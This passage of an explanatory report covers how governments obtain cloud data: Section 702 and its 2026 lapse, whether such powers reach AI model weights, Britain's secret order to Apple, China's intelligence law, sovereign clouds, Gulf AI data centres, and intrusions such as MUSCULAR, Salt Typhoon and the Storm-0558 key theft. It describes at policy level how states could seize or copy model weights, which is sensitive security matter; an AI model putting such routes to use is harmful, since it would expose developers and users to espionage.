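A third company won its case. In 2022 it refused a directive, arguing that the service in question did not make it an "electronic communication service provider", the kind of company that Section 702 covers. The company accepted directives for another of its services, according to the surveillance blog emptywheel's reading of the redacted opinions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which summarises American court cases, the judge found that the company did not provide communication services in the role at issue and had no access to the communications. The government lost its appeal in 2023.

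The published opinions black out the company's business, but the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that it was a data centre for cloud computing. In a letter published by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, civil society groups quote a senator as saying that the court had told Congress to "close this loophole".

In April 2024, Congress expanded the definition of "electronic communication service provider" in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The new definition adds any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It excludes homes, hotels, restaurants and some community facilities. The old definition required access to the communications themselves, so a company that only housed and powered other people's servers had a good argument that it was exempt. Now an agency can make such a company help, perhaps without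 the server owners' knowledge.

Critics said the wording could also cover an office landlord or anyone who services a router. The Justice Department promised to apply it only to the type of provider in the court case. A bill reproduced by the campaign group Restore the Fourth refers to the two rulings to narrow the definition, but ODNI's April 2026 summary of the law still gives the wide wording. The agencies still need a foreign target abroad, and encryption may leave a data-centre owner with nothing readable to provide. So the change probably gives the government more places to collect data without much increasing the amount it can read.

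### How the law lapsed while collection continued

The 2024 law extended Section 702 for only two years, to 20 April 2026. That month, Republican leaders in the House of Representatives failed to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, so Congress extended Section 702 to 30 April, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the two chambers agreed only on another extension, to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

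Some members of Congress wanted the agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to temporarily lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. Democratic support for Section 702 collapsed, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. A last attempt at a short extension failed, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

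Collection continued, however, because the surveillance court had approved new certifications in March 2026, and existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that providers must still comply and keep their protection from customers' lawsuits, and that the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

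Yahoo's case is a precedent against any provider that cites the lapse as a reason to refuse. The Protect America Act expired while Yahoo was fighting directives issued under it, and the surveillance court held that it could still enforce those directives. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that people on all sides of the debate expect new challenges to fail too, though some lawmakers fear that companies might stop providing data while the courts decide.

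In November the heads of the Justice Department, the CIA and the intelligence agencies' coordinating office asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that some members wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, but by 18 November they had not decided whether to. If Congress does nothing before the certifications run out, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies could hardly obtain separate orders for 350,000 targets.

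The warrant that reformers want would protect Americans whose messages the agencies collect while watching someone else, but the agencies could still collect and search the data of a foreign company such as the Lyon firm without one.

### What the disclosure figures show

AWS reports that between 2020, when it began counting, and June 2025, it gave the American government no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States. It attributes this to legal safeguards, Justice Department policy and the technical controls it offers. AWS also promises to redirect requests to the customer where it can and to challenge those that are too broad or conflict with the law.

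Other decisions also show that judges scrutinize the government's requests. In January 2025 the surveillance court rejected an application to use a secret technique because the government had not shown probable cause. A month later it rejected the proposed drug-trafficking certification, which it approved in April after the government had changed the rules on Americans' information. But that dispute concerned protections for Americans, and no lawyer represents foreign cloud customers before the court.

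Amazon's figure does not count content stored in the United States, content from individuals' accounts, or records such as names and login times. AWS's explanation deals with criminal warrants and does not mention Section 702. AWS's claim of no disclosures to "the U.S. government" is broad enough to include intelligence orders, but outsiders cannot check it against classified directives. Federal law lets companies publish the number of national security demands they receive only in wide bands. The lowest band starts at zero, so a company that received no orders can report the same band as one that received dozens.

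Even if Amazon's figure is complete, the government may have been able to obtain this kind of data much more often than it did. Investigators may have gone to the customers instead, or found what they needed in email accounts at Microsoft and Google. A European company deciding where to store its files can reasonably take some comfort from five years without a disclosure. The figure is less useful to a company that fears the United States might one day consider it a target, because most of Amazon's customers are not targets.

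### Whether these powers reach AI models

Congress wrote these laws with messages and customer records in mind, but some of their wording also fits AI development. The Stored Communications Act covers files that customers send to a computing service for storage or processing, and material the service creates by processing them. The drafters were thinking of companies that sent their data to someone else's mainframe. An AI company does much the same when it uploads training data to a rented cloud, and processing that data produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model.

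A judge could therefore probably approve a warrant for model weights or training data held by a cloud provider if they were evidence of a crime, such as the theft of a rival's AI model. No court appears to have ruled on this in a published decision. Investigators could also get an ordinary search warrant against the AI company itself.

National security letters cannot be used to obtain either kind of data. The FBI could once seek a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to certain national security investigations, and such an order might have covered a copy of a model. Congress let that power expire in March 2020. For most new investigations, the replacement covers only transport companies, hotels, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental firms.

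Under Section 702, the government cannot target OpenAI or Anthropic, because FISA treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "U.S. person". It could probably still direct such a company to hand over a foreign target's conversations with a chatbot, since the company stores them, but this would not give the government the model.

A French AI company that trains its models on an American cloud has less protection, because a foreign company can be a target. The agencies would have to show that it was likely to have intelligence in one of the approved categories. A company that builds systems for the French armed forces might fall under "foreign governments and related entities", while one that makes shopping assistants probably would not. If a company did qualify, the agencies might be able to obtain its stored files as well as its email. It is not publicly known whether they can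 use a cloud storage account as an identifier, as they use an email address.

It is also unclear whether an agency could use Section 702 to make an American provider retrieve models that the laboratory kept only in Europe. Section 702 has no equivalent of the CLOUD Act's rule on data stored abroad, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as a power for surveillance inside the United States.

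The United States also says it does not take foreign trade secrets to help its own companies. The U.S. Department of Justice gives that assurance about warrants, and a 2022 executive order forbids electronic spying for that purpose. But the order allows agencies to collect commercial secrets to protect national security, and a government that regards advanced AI as a military technology could use that exception.

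These powers let agencies obtain data, but none clearly lets them change it. The CLOUD Act, for example, requires providers to "preserve, backup, or disclose" what they hold. An agency that wanted to plant a flaw in a model would need other legal authority or would have to do it covertly.

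## Legal orders from other states and the promise of sovereign clouds

A state can put legal pressure on a cloud provider if the company is based there, keeps servers there or has staff living there. Suppose the Lyon engineering firm kept its files with Alibaba, a Chinese provider, in a data centre in Frankfurt. China could give orders to Alibaba's head office in Hangzhou, and Germany could send police to the data centre. If an administrator with access to the files lived in a third country, that country could threaten the administrator with prison.

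Legislators can claim wider jurisdiction than this, for example over any company with customers in their country. But to enforce such a law, a government usually needs something it can act against, such as an office, revenue or an employee.

### Britain's order to Apple

Under Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister can give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", an order to build or keep the means of helping with surveillance. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance, as Keenan and Basri explain in *The Ticker Tape* (2026), so the agencies still need a separate warrant or authorisation to get anyone's data. But a notice can require an operator to be able to remove encryption it has applied. A cloud provider might therefore have to keep the keys to its default encryption. A notice would be much less useful against a file the Lyon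 firm had encrypted on its own computers before uploading it.

The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and it must be approved by a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance. Section 255 of the same act also requires the minister to consult the company first and to weigh the cost, technical feasibility and number of users. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds to its demands. Neither the company nor its employees may reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission.

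The minister can give a notice to a company outside Britain and require it to act abroad. Under the act, the government can ask a British court to enforce such a notice against a foreign company if the notice supports interception or the collection of communications records, but not if it supports only official hacking.

Britain gave Apple a notice in January 2025, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage service that keeps the encryption keys to most of a user's data on the user's own devices. Without the setting, Apple holds the keys and can hand over readable data in response to a warrant. The *Washington Post* revealed the notice in February, and Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users the same month. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court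 confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have effectively complied by doing so.

The British government may have wanted more than that. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that a court filing described the order as covering iCloud customers anywhere in the world. The American government objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported that Britain issued a new order in September. It covered only British users, according to Constantin's *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (2026).

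Apple had challenged the first order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim after what its judges called a "change of circumstances" (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. On 19 November the judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice, which the government had refused to admit for almost two years. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The judges accepted that publishing the notice's content would damage national security, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

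The secrecy rule also restricted what Apple could tell its own government. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

A government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Even if that is right, the order has affected far more people than the agencies will ever investigate, because nobody in Britain can now switch the setting on. Britain achieved this without being Apple's home state, though a smaller country would have had less to threaten Apple with. The order also led to a public dispute with the United States, Britain's closest ally, which seems to have won protection for people outside Britain.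 The US president and vice president took Apple's side, which they might not have done for a smaller company.

### How far China's law reaches

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires "all organizations and citizens" to assist state intelligence work and keep what they know about it secret. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty applies outside China.

Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) sets out the broad reading. The Swedish law firm notes that the duty to help has no stated geographical limit, while China's Cyber Security Law of the same period explicitly applies to networks within the country. It concludes that the intelligence law covers every company established in China, including foreign-owned ones, and could also cover Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries and Chinese citizens wherever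 they live. A foreign parent company would not have to help merely because it owned a Chinese subsidiary. The firm based its analysis on an English translation and on international law, and did not try to establish how Chinese courts would interpret the text.

On the narrow reading, the duty to assist applies only inside China. Lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued this in a 2018 opinion for the telecoms company Huawei, which was trying to persuade the American authorities that its foreign subsidiaries were safe to buy from. The requirement that organisations assist "according to the law" also supports this reading, because it suggests that an agency needs a specific legal power for each demand. Murray Scot Tanner noted in Lawfare in 2017 that the law covers intelligence work "at home or abroad", but that phrase describes where the agencies may operate and does not settle who has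 to help them.

For the Frankfurt data centre, the disagreement probably makes little practical difference. Alibaba's senior managers are in China, where the law applies under either reading. The Chinese authorities could tell them to instruct the German subsidiary to hand over data, and Mannheimer Swartling notes that a parent could replace managers who refused. Germany could punish the subsidiary only if it learned that the subsidiary had complied.

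The difference matters more for a Chinese citizen working for Amazon in Frankfurt, who has a legal duty to help Chinese intelligence only under the broad reading. The legal position is clearer inside China. The American counterintelligence agency NCSC (2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese nationals working there for American firms to assist intelligence efforts.

### Apple's data in Guizhou

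China can also use its position as host state. CNA's *China's National Security Laws* lists several laws that give the government grounds to demand data or encryption keys from foreign firms operating there. To meet a requirement to keep Chinese users' data in the country, Apple handed the operation of its Chinese iCloud service to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company with ties to the Chinese government, on 28 February 2018. Apple told customers that it would not build a "backdoor" for third parties, as Reisinger reported in *Here's When Apple Will Hand Over Chinese iCloud Data* (2018). By July, GCBD had moved the data to the servers of state-owned China Telecom, according to MacRumors (2018).

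Apple first kept the encryption keys abroad but had to move them to China, according to Fortune (2021), citing a *New York Times* investigation. Apple also changed its user agreement to make GCBD the legal owner of Chinese customers' iCloud data. Chinese authorities could then request the data from GCBD, a local company, instead of from Apple, which American law restricts from giving users' content to foreign governments.

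Apple replied that it still controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security. The *Times* found no proof that the Chinese government had read the data. But Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher who examined the documents for the newspaper, was convinced that the government could break into the servers. China may not need to break in, because it has legal power over the company that owns the data, the company that stores it and the people who work in the building.

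As with Microsoft Cloud Germany, using a local operator made it easier for the local state to get the data and harder for the United States. Customers are safer under this arrangement if they have more reason to fear the United States than the local state.

### Israel's reported signal

Some governments write protections against foreign legal orders into their cloud contracts. In October 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported on Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. According to leaked documents, Israel worried that a foreign court might order one of the companies to hand over Israel's data and forbid the company to tell Israel.

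The documents described a way around such a gag. The company would pay the Israeli government a small sum based on the telephone code of the country making the demand. The American code is 1, so the company would pay 1,000 shekels after an American order. If it could not reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels.

Google denied that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or anywhere else. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its duty to keep lawful orders confidential. Neither reply settles whether the signed contract included the clause, and no evidence has emerged that either company made such a payment. A company that did so could be punished for breaking the gag order, and the warning would come only after it had handed over the data.

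### Five kinds of sovereign cloud

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service that is meant to keep a customer's data out of the reach of foreign governments. Providers use the term for several arrangements, which they often combine.

| Arrangement | Pressure it removes | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Local storage: the data stays in the customer's country | Other countries can no longer seize the machines | The provider's home state can order it to retrieve the data from abroad |
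| Local staff: only residents run and support the service | Other countries can no longer order an administrator living there to open the data | The parent company can still give instructions and send software |
| Local legal entity: a company under local law runs the service | The home state loses its direct hold if the operator is truly independent | If the operator is a subsidiary, a court may find that the parent controls it |
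| Local keys: the customer or a local firm holds the encryption keys | The provider can hand over only ciphertext | The data is usually readable while a program works on it |
| Full disconnection: the machines have no link to the provider | The provider cannot retrieve data or change the software remotely | The customer still installs the provider's updates |

None of these arrangements protects data from the state where the servers are located, and most bring more of the service under that state's control. A ministry may want this from a cloud in its own country, but it does not help a company that fears its own government.

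Microsoft's testimony to a French Senate committee on public procurement on 10 June 2025 showed the limits of local storage. A senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He also said that Microsoft contested unfounded requests and had to comply with valid ones. Microsoft was selling cloud services to the French state, so it had a strong reason to give the guarantee if it could, although the testimony added no new fact about American law.

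Computer Weekly, a British trade publication, later put five questions about British customers' data to AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle. Oracle did not reply. The answers appear in Computer Weekly's *Is cloud data sovereignty all just a case of 'Trust me, bro'?*

The companies gave very different answers when asked how they would technically prevent an American order from exposing customer data. AWS repeated its claim that even its own operators cannot access customers' content. Microsoft promised to challenge every government request for the data of public-sector or commercial customers in the EU wherever it had lawful grounds, a pledge that does not mention Britain. IBM declined to answer directly because it thought the question mixed separate issues. Google described only its disconnected product, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, and said its response to a warrant for data held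 there would be "Inability to Comply". It added that anyone who wanted the data would have to raid the customer's premises, and that local law would govern the raid.

Microsoft said that customers could keep their encryption keys in their own or a third party's hardware, and that it could process data without having the keys. It did not explain how this works for an ordinary service such as email search, and Computer Weekly objected that Microsoft's software has to decrypt the messages to search them. IBM said decryption takes place briefly in memory, under the control of the customer's application.

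Updates are the hardest problem for a connected sovereign cloud. Google wrote that it "pushes updated code silently" in its standard cloud, often several times a day. Computer Weekly argued that an American court could force a provider to sign an update containing spyware, and that local staff could not find a well-hidden backdoor in several gigabytes of compiled code. AWS answered that only employees in the EU can deploy updates in its European Sovereign Cloud, and that some of them have independent access to a copy of the source code. This is better protection than Computer Weekly suggested, because source code is far easier to check than compiled code. But staff would still have to notice a small, deliberate flaw among many ordinary changes.

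There is no public case of the United States forcing a cloud provider to send out a malicious update, and it is doubtful whether Section 702's duty to give technical assistance goes that far. For most customers, an order for existing data is the more realistic danger. A foreign ministry cannot rule out a forced malicious update, and has more reason than most customers to pay for a disconnected cloud.

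The customer or a local partner tests each update to Google's disconnected product, then carries it in by hand. A tampered update could still corrupt the data, but it could not send anything out without a network. Britain's Ministry of Defence bought this product in 2025 for £400 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud and data sovereignty caught in a paradox*. But a disconnected customer gives up much of what makes cloud computing cheap, including shared machines and automatic maintenance. AWS's European service keeps its connections but moves identity management and billing into the EU, so it does not depend on control planes in Virginia.

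### AI data centres in the Gulf

AI companies that build data centres abroad come under the authority of another state. In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to run it. G42's chairman at the time, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, with authority over much of the state's security apparatus.

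A host state could order the local operating company to hand over customer records, conversations with a chatbot or a copy of a model. It could give the same order to an engineer living in the country and forbid the engineer to tell head office. It could also require the operator to keep encryption keys locally, as Apple has done in China, or threaten to cut off its electricity.

Seizing the data centre would probably yield less data than people expect, because disks are normally encrypted and a machine's ordinary memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. If the keys were abroad, the state would have many valuable chips and a lot of encrypted data it could not read. It would get more from machines that were still running, because a model's weights have to be on the chips when it answers users, usually in readable form. A government that wanted the weights would therefore do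 better to quietly compel or recruit someone while the data centre was working normally.

The host state also has a lot to lose, because the United States controls exports of advanced AI chips and the Gulf states need a continuing supply. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Under a programme it created in 2024, the department can also approve a foreign data centre in advance. It examines the centre's owners, customers and security measures, can inspect the site, and may ask the host government for assurances.

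The American government designed these conditions largely to keep chips and computing power from reaching China. They offer less protection against the host state, because an inspector can count chips but would have trouble detecting that someone had copied a file. Another rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but the Trump administration announced in May that it was dropping the rule. The main penalty for a host state that stole a model would be the loss of future chips, and the United States could impose it only if it discovered the theft.

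An AI company can reduce its exposure by keeping its unreleased models and training code at home and using foreign sites only to serve customers. Any models it serves from Abu Dhabi would still be within the host state's reach. The United States would also keep its legal authority over the American operators, so customer data stored in the Gulf could be subject to orders from both governments.

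## Access without the provider's knowledge: tapped links and stolen credentials

A state that has no legal power over a provider, or that wants to hide its interest from it, has to take the data covertly. It can copy the data as it travels between data centres, or it can obtain a key or login that lets it pass as a legitimate user. American, British, Chinese and Russian services have each used one of these methods against large technology companies.

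### MUSCULAR

In 2013 the NSA and Britain's GCHQ were copying the traffic between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. The *Washington Post* revealed the programme, called MUSCULAR, that October from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The Tico Times reprinted the article as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013).

Both companies kept data in several parts of the world and connected the sites with private fibre-optic cables that they owned or leased. Google encrypted the traffic between its users and its gateway servers, but the gateways decrypted the data before sending it over the private cables. A hand-drawn sketch on an NSA slide shows the gateway with a smiley face and a note that encryption is "added and removed here!"

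GCHQ copied everything from an interception point outside the United States into a store that held three to five days of traffic. NSA software then unpacked the special formats that Google and Yahoo used inside their own networks. Filters discarded traffic the agencies didn't want, such as that from Google's web-indexing program. The British operators let the NSA use 100,000 search terms, more than twice as many as the agency was using in PRISM.

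In the 30 days before 9 January 2013, the programme sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters, or about six million a day. Some records showed only who had emailed whom and when, while others contained text, sound or video, so the total is not a count of messages the agencies could read. Yahoo sometimes moved a user's entire email archive from one data centre to another. The agencies could copy the archive during the transfer and get years of old messages from someone they had only just become interested in.

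The NSA could already demand data from both companies under Section 702. It still had a reason to tap the cables, because the surveillance court has no authority over collection abroad and Congress supervises such collection much less closely. In 2011 a judge on that court ruled that a smaller programme of the same kind, on cables inside the United States, was illegal. A provider's home state may therefore break in even when it can also send a legal order.

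Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said on the day of the story that the agency had no access to Google's or Yahoo's servers. *Reason* pointed out that the *Post* had described taps on the cables between data centres, which Alexander's answer did not cover. Barton Gellman, one of the *Post*'s reporters, told PBS that the NSA documents contained material that existed only inside the companies' private networks, but he did not know where the tap was or exactly how it worked. *How we know the NSA had access to internal Google and Yahoo* (2013) reports that Mike Hearn of Google's security team was furious and wrote that Google had designed the system to keep criminals out.

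Google said it had not known about the tapping. A tap on a cable leaves nothing in the provider's logs, because nobody logs in or requests a file from the storage system. The *Post* did not report when the tapping began.

Google had started encrypting its private links before the story appeared, although Schneier's *A Fraying of the Public/Private Surveillance Partnership* describes the decision as a response to it. Google's head of security engineering, Eric Grosse, said in September 2013 that the company was racing to encrypt the links and called the contest with government agencies "an arms race". Yahoo had announced no such plan when the story appeared, but it promised in November to encrypt its links and finished by the end of March 2014. Microsoft announced in December 2013 that it would do the same.

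If the Lyon engineering firm had stored its design file with Google in 2012, the agencies could have read the file as Google copied it between data centres. Encrypting the links probably made bulk tapping much less useful against the big providers and made stolen credentials more valuable.

### Wiretap systems as targets

A company that receives surveillance orders needs a system for finding and copying the data, and records of the orders. Both are attractive to foreign intelligence services, because theَ system can give them access to people's messages and the records can show which of their agents the police are watching.

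In an early example, intruders broke into Vodafone's Greek mobile network before the 2004 Olympics in Athens and turned on wiretapping functions built into its equipment. They listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, as the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* described in 2007.

Google was a victim of Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign in 2009 against more than two dozen companies. The hackers used a zero-day vulnerability in Microsoft's Internet Explorer to take over employees' computers. Google detected them in mid-December and announced the attack in January 2010. It said the hackers had stolen intellectual property and gotten into two Gmail accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details but not the text of messages.

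In May 2013, the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed current and former officials, reported that the hackers had also reached a database with years of information about American surveillance orders. Google's announcement had not mentioned such orders. If the officials were right, the database mattered much more than the Gmail accounts, because China could have learned which of its agents the United States had discovered, and could have warned them or used them to feed the FBI false information.

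Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the hackers had also looked for the source code of its login system, the engineers who wrote it and the place where the company managed the keys for its login cookies. Google has linked the group behind Aurora to at least one entity tied to the hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023. According to The Record, Dmitri Alperovitch, the Board's acting deputy chair, also connected the 2023 hackers to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, a security company whose small devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. A group that works on login systems for more than a decade can build expertise that RAND's budget figures do not include.

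The largest known breach of telephone companies became public in 2024. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese group called Salt Typhoon entered at least nine major American telecoms and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. It targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The breaches spanned several years, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

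The FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported a month earlier that the hackers had reached the systems telecoms companies use to carry out wiretaps. The agencies' statement supports part of that report but does not show that the hackers could start their own wiretaps.

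Salt Typhoon seems to have used ordinary methods. American and allied agencies said in August 2025 that the hackers had succeeded by exploiting publicly known flaws, and that investigators had seen no zero-days. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment involved, found they had mostly used stolen logins and had stayed in one network for more than three years. A White House official said that at one company, a single administrator's account controlled more than 100,000 routers. Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, said the agency had first noticed the group on federal networks, before anyone understood how large the campaign was.

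A consultant warned CISA in a 2022 report that American phone networks had serious structural weaknesses, but the agency kept the report secret for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published it, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the breaches. The evidence for this is mixed. One of the weaknesses in the report was SS7, an old system that phone networks use to exchange information about calls. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get into the American networks through SS7, though one said the hackers used it for some early reconnaissance. General standards for passwords and updates might have helped more.

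*Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission adopted new safeguards after the breaches but has since withdrawn them. House investigators found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms companies still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States. One company's network appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That does not prove the company helped, because internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about its purpose.

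A state with access to a phone network normally cannot read the files people send to a cloud, because TLS encrypts them in transit. But it can read text messages, which many people use to receive login codes, and could combine such a code with a stolen password to enter someone's cloud account.

### A signing key from 2016

In May 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for organisations. The group had one of Microsoft's signing keys, which let it forge login tokens and read the email without passwords. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated the intrusion with Microsoft's cooperation and interviewed 20 organisations and experts. It produced the most detailed account of a state breaking into a large cloud provider.

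Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The key belonged to a login system that was more than 20 years old and served consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Staff replaced the system's keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning about old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

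Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a consumer key opened a government department's mailboxes, which it should not have been able to do. In 2018 the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one place to help developers whose programs served both kinds of customer. It gave developers a software library that checked whether a token's signature was genuine, but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. The mail system's developers began using the shared list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that the library made both checks. From then on, the system accepted tokens for business and government mailboxes even if they were signed with a consumer key.

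The key and this flaw together let the hackers open almost any Exchange Online account in the world. They entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, as well as 503 related personal accounts. The victims included US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Don Bacon, a congressman who sits on the House Armed Services Committee. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Several of the State Department victims were preparing for the secretary of state's visit to Beijing that June.

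The hackers chose a small number of targets, although the key gave them the means for bulk access. Microsoft thinks they limited themselves to avoid detection, and the Board thinks they also gave priority to valuable information that would soon be out of date. The key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, but Microsoft found no sign that the hackers used it for this.

### How the State Department noticed

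The State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June. Its security team had studied which programs normally opened its mailboxes and written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", for anything unusual. The alert used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft offered only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

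CISA later reproduced the email theft with legitimate tokens and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in this log. But few if any of the other victims had paid for it, and Microsoft could not give them records from before it turned the log on for them. Microsoft first reported that the hackers had taken data from the Commerce Department on 21 June, but records later showed that they had got in on 6 June. Even with the log, a small organisation would have struggled to search so much data.

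Microsoft initially assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. British investigators suspected that the hackers were stealing tokens from victims' devices, so they spent two days collecting the devices. On 26 June, Microsoft realised that the tokens had not come from its own login system. It cancelled the key, and the hackers almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes with deceptive emails.

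Some victims took Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them. Bacon received an email asking him to change his password and thought it looked fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. He learned about the intrusion from the FBI a month later.

### How the hackers got the key

Nobody has established how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned a team to each. One hypothesis was that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it, and another was that China had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months after the discovery, the company was still investigating.

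Microsoft suspects that the theft of the key was connected to an earlier intrusion. In 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already infected the computer of an Affirmed engineer, who then received a Microsoft login. Between April and August 2021, the hackers used that access to search Microsoft's internal documents for information about its login systems and how it ran its cloud. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that they found the key there.

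In September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation for the theft of the key. It said that a computer in the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump, had included the key by mistake. Staff had then moved the file to a less protected network, where the hackers could have found it through the engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs that could prove the theft.

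Microsoft soon realised it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after the Board asked about it repeatedly. The company had considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers had relied on the explanation and wrongly believed Microsoft knew how the hackers had got in. If a provider does not know how a key was stolen, it cannot be sure it has closed the way in or that the thieves took no other keys.

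Microsoft still says its leading hypothesis is that a mistake let the key leave the protected system and the hackers then stole it through an engineer's account. This is plausible and fits the hackers' searches in 2021, but the company has no record of the key leaving.

### Why the Board called the intrusion preventable

The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and blamed a culture at Microsoft that gave security too little priority. Automatic key replacement would have made the 2016 key useless, and a correct check of the key's type would have protected the government mailboxes. Microsoft might have detected the forgeries itself if it had checked whether tokens matched those its system produced.

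Other providers told the Board that they had protections Microsoft lacked. After Aurora, Google rebuilt its login system to record each token it issues in a database, as far as possible. If someone forges a token with a stolen key, Google finds no record of it and rejects it. Google also automated key replacement where it could, and shortened the time it accepts tokens that it cannot check against the database.

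In Amazon's main system, by contrast, each user or role has a separate secret, from which the software derives a narrower key to sign each request. Someone who copies a signed request can at most repeat that request, and there is no token that a thief could steal and reuse to do anything the user can do. Oracle gives every customer a separate pair of keys, so one customer's key can't open another customer's account.

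These designs would have made the 2023 attack much harder. But the descriptions come from the companies' own briefings, and a strong login system does not protect a provider against other kinds of attack. The Board was also judging Microsoft after the attack, when the danger of one neglected key was easy to see, although Microsoft had known since 2021 that it was no longer replacing its consumer keys.

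In response, Microsoft said it would strengthen its systems and add better sensors and logs (Fortune, 2024). Rob Joyce, a Board member who formerly led the NSA's hacking unit, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to replace outdated technology and improve its basic security.

### A test account and a forgotten interface

In late November 2023, the Russian group Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft by a much simpler method. The group, which the American government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, tried common passwords on a limited number of accounts. It made few attempts so that it would not be noticed or locked out. One password opened an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

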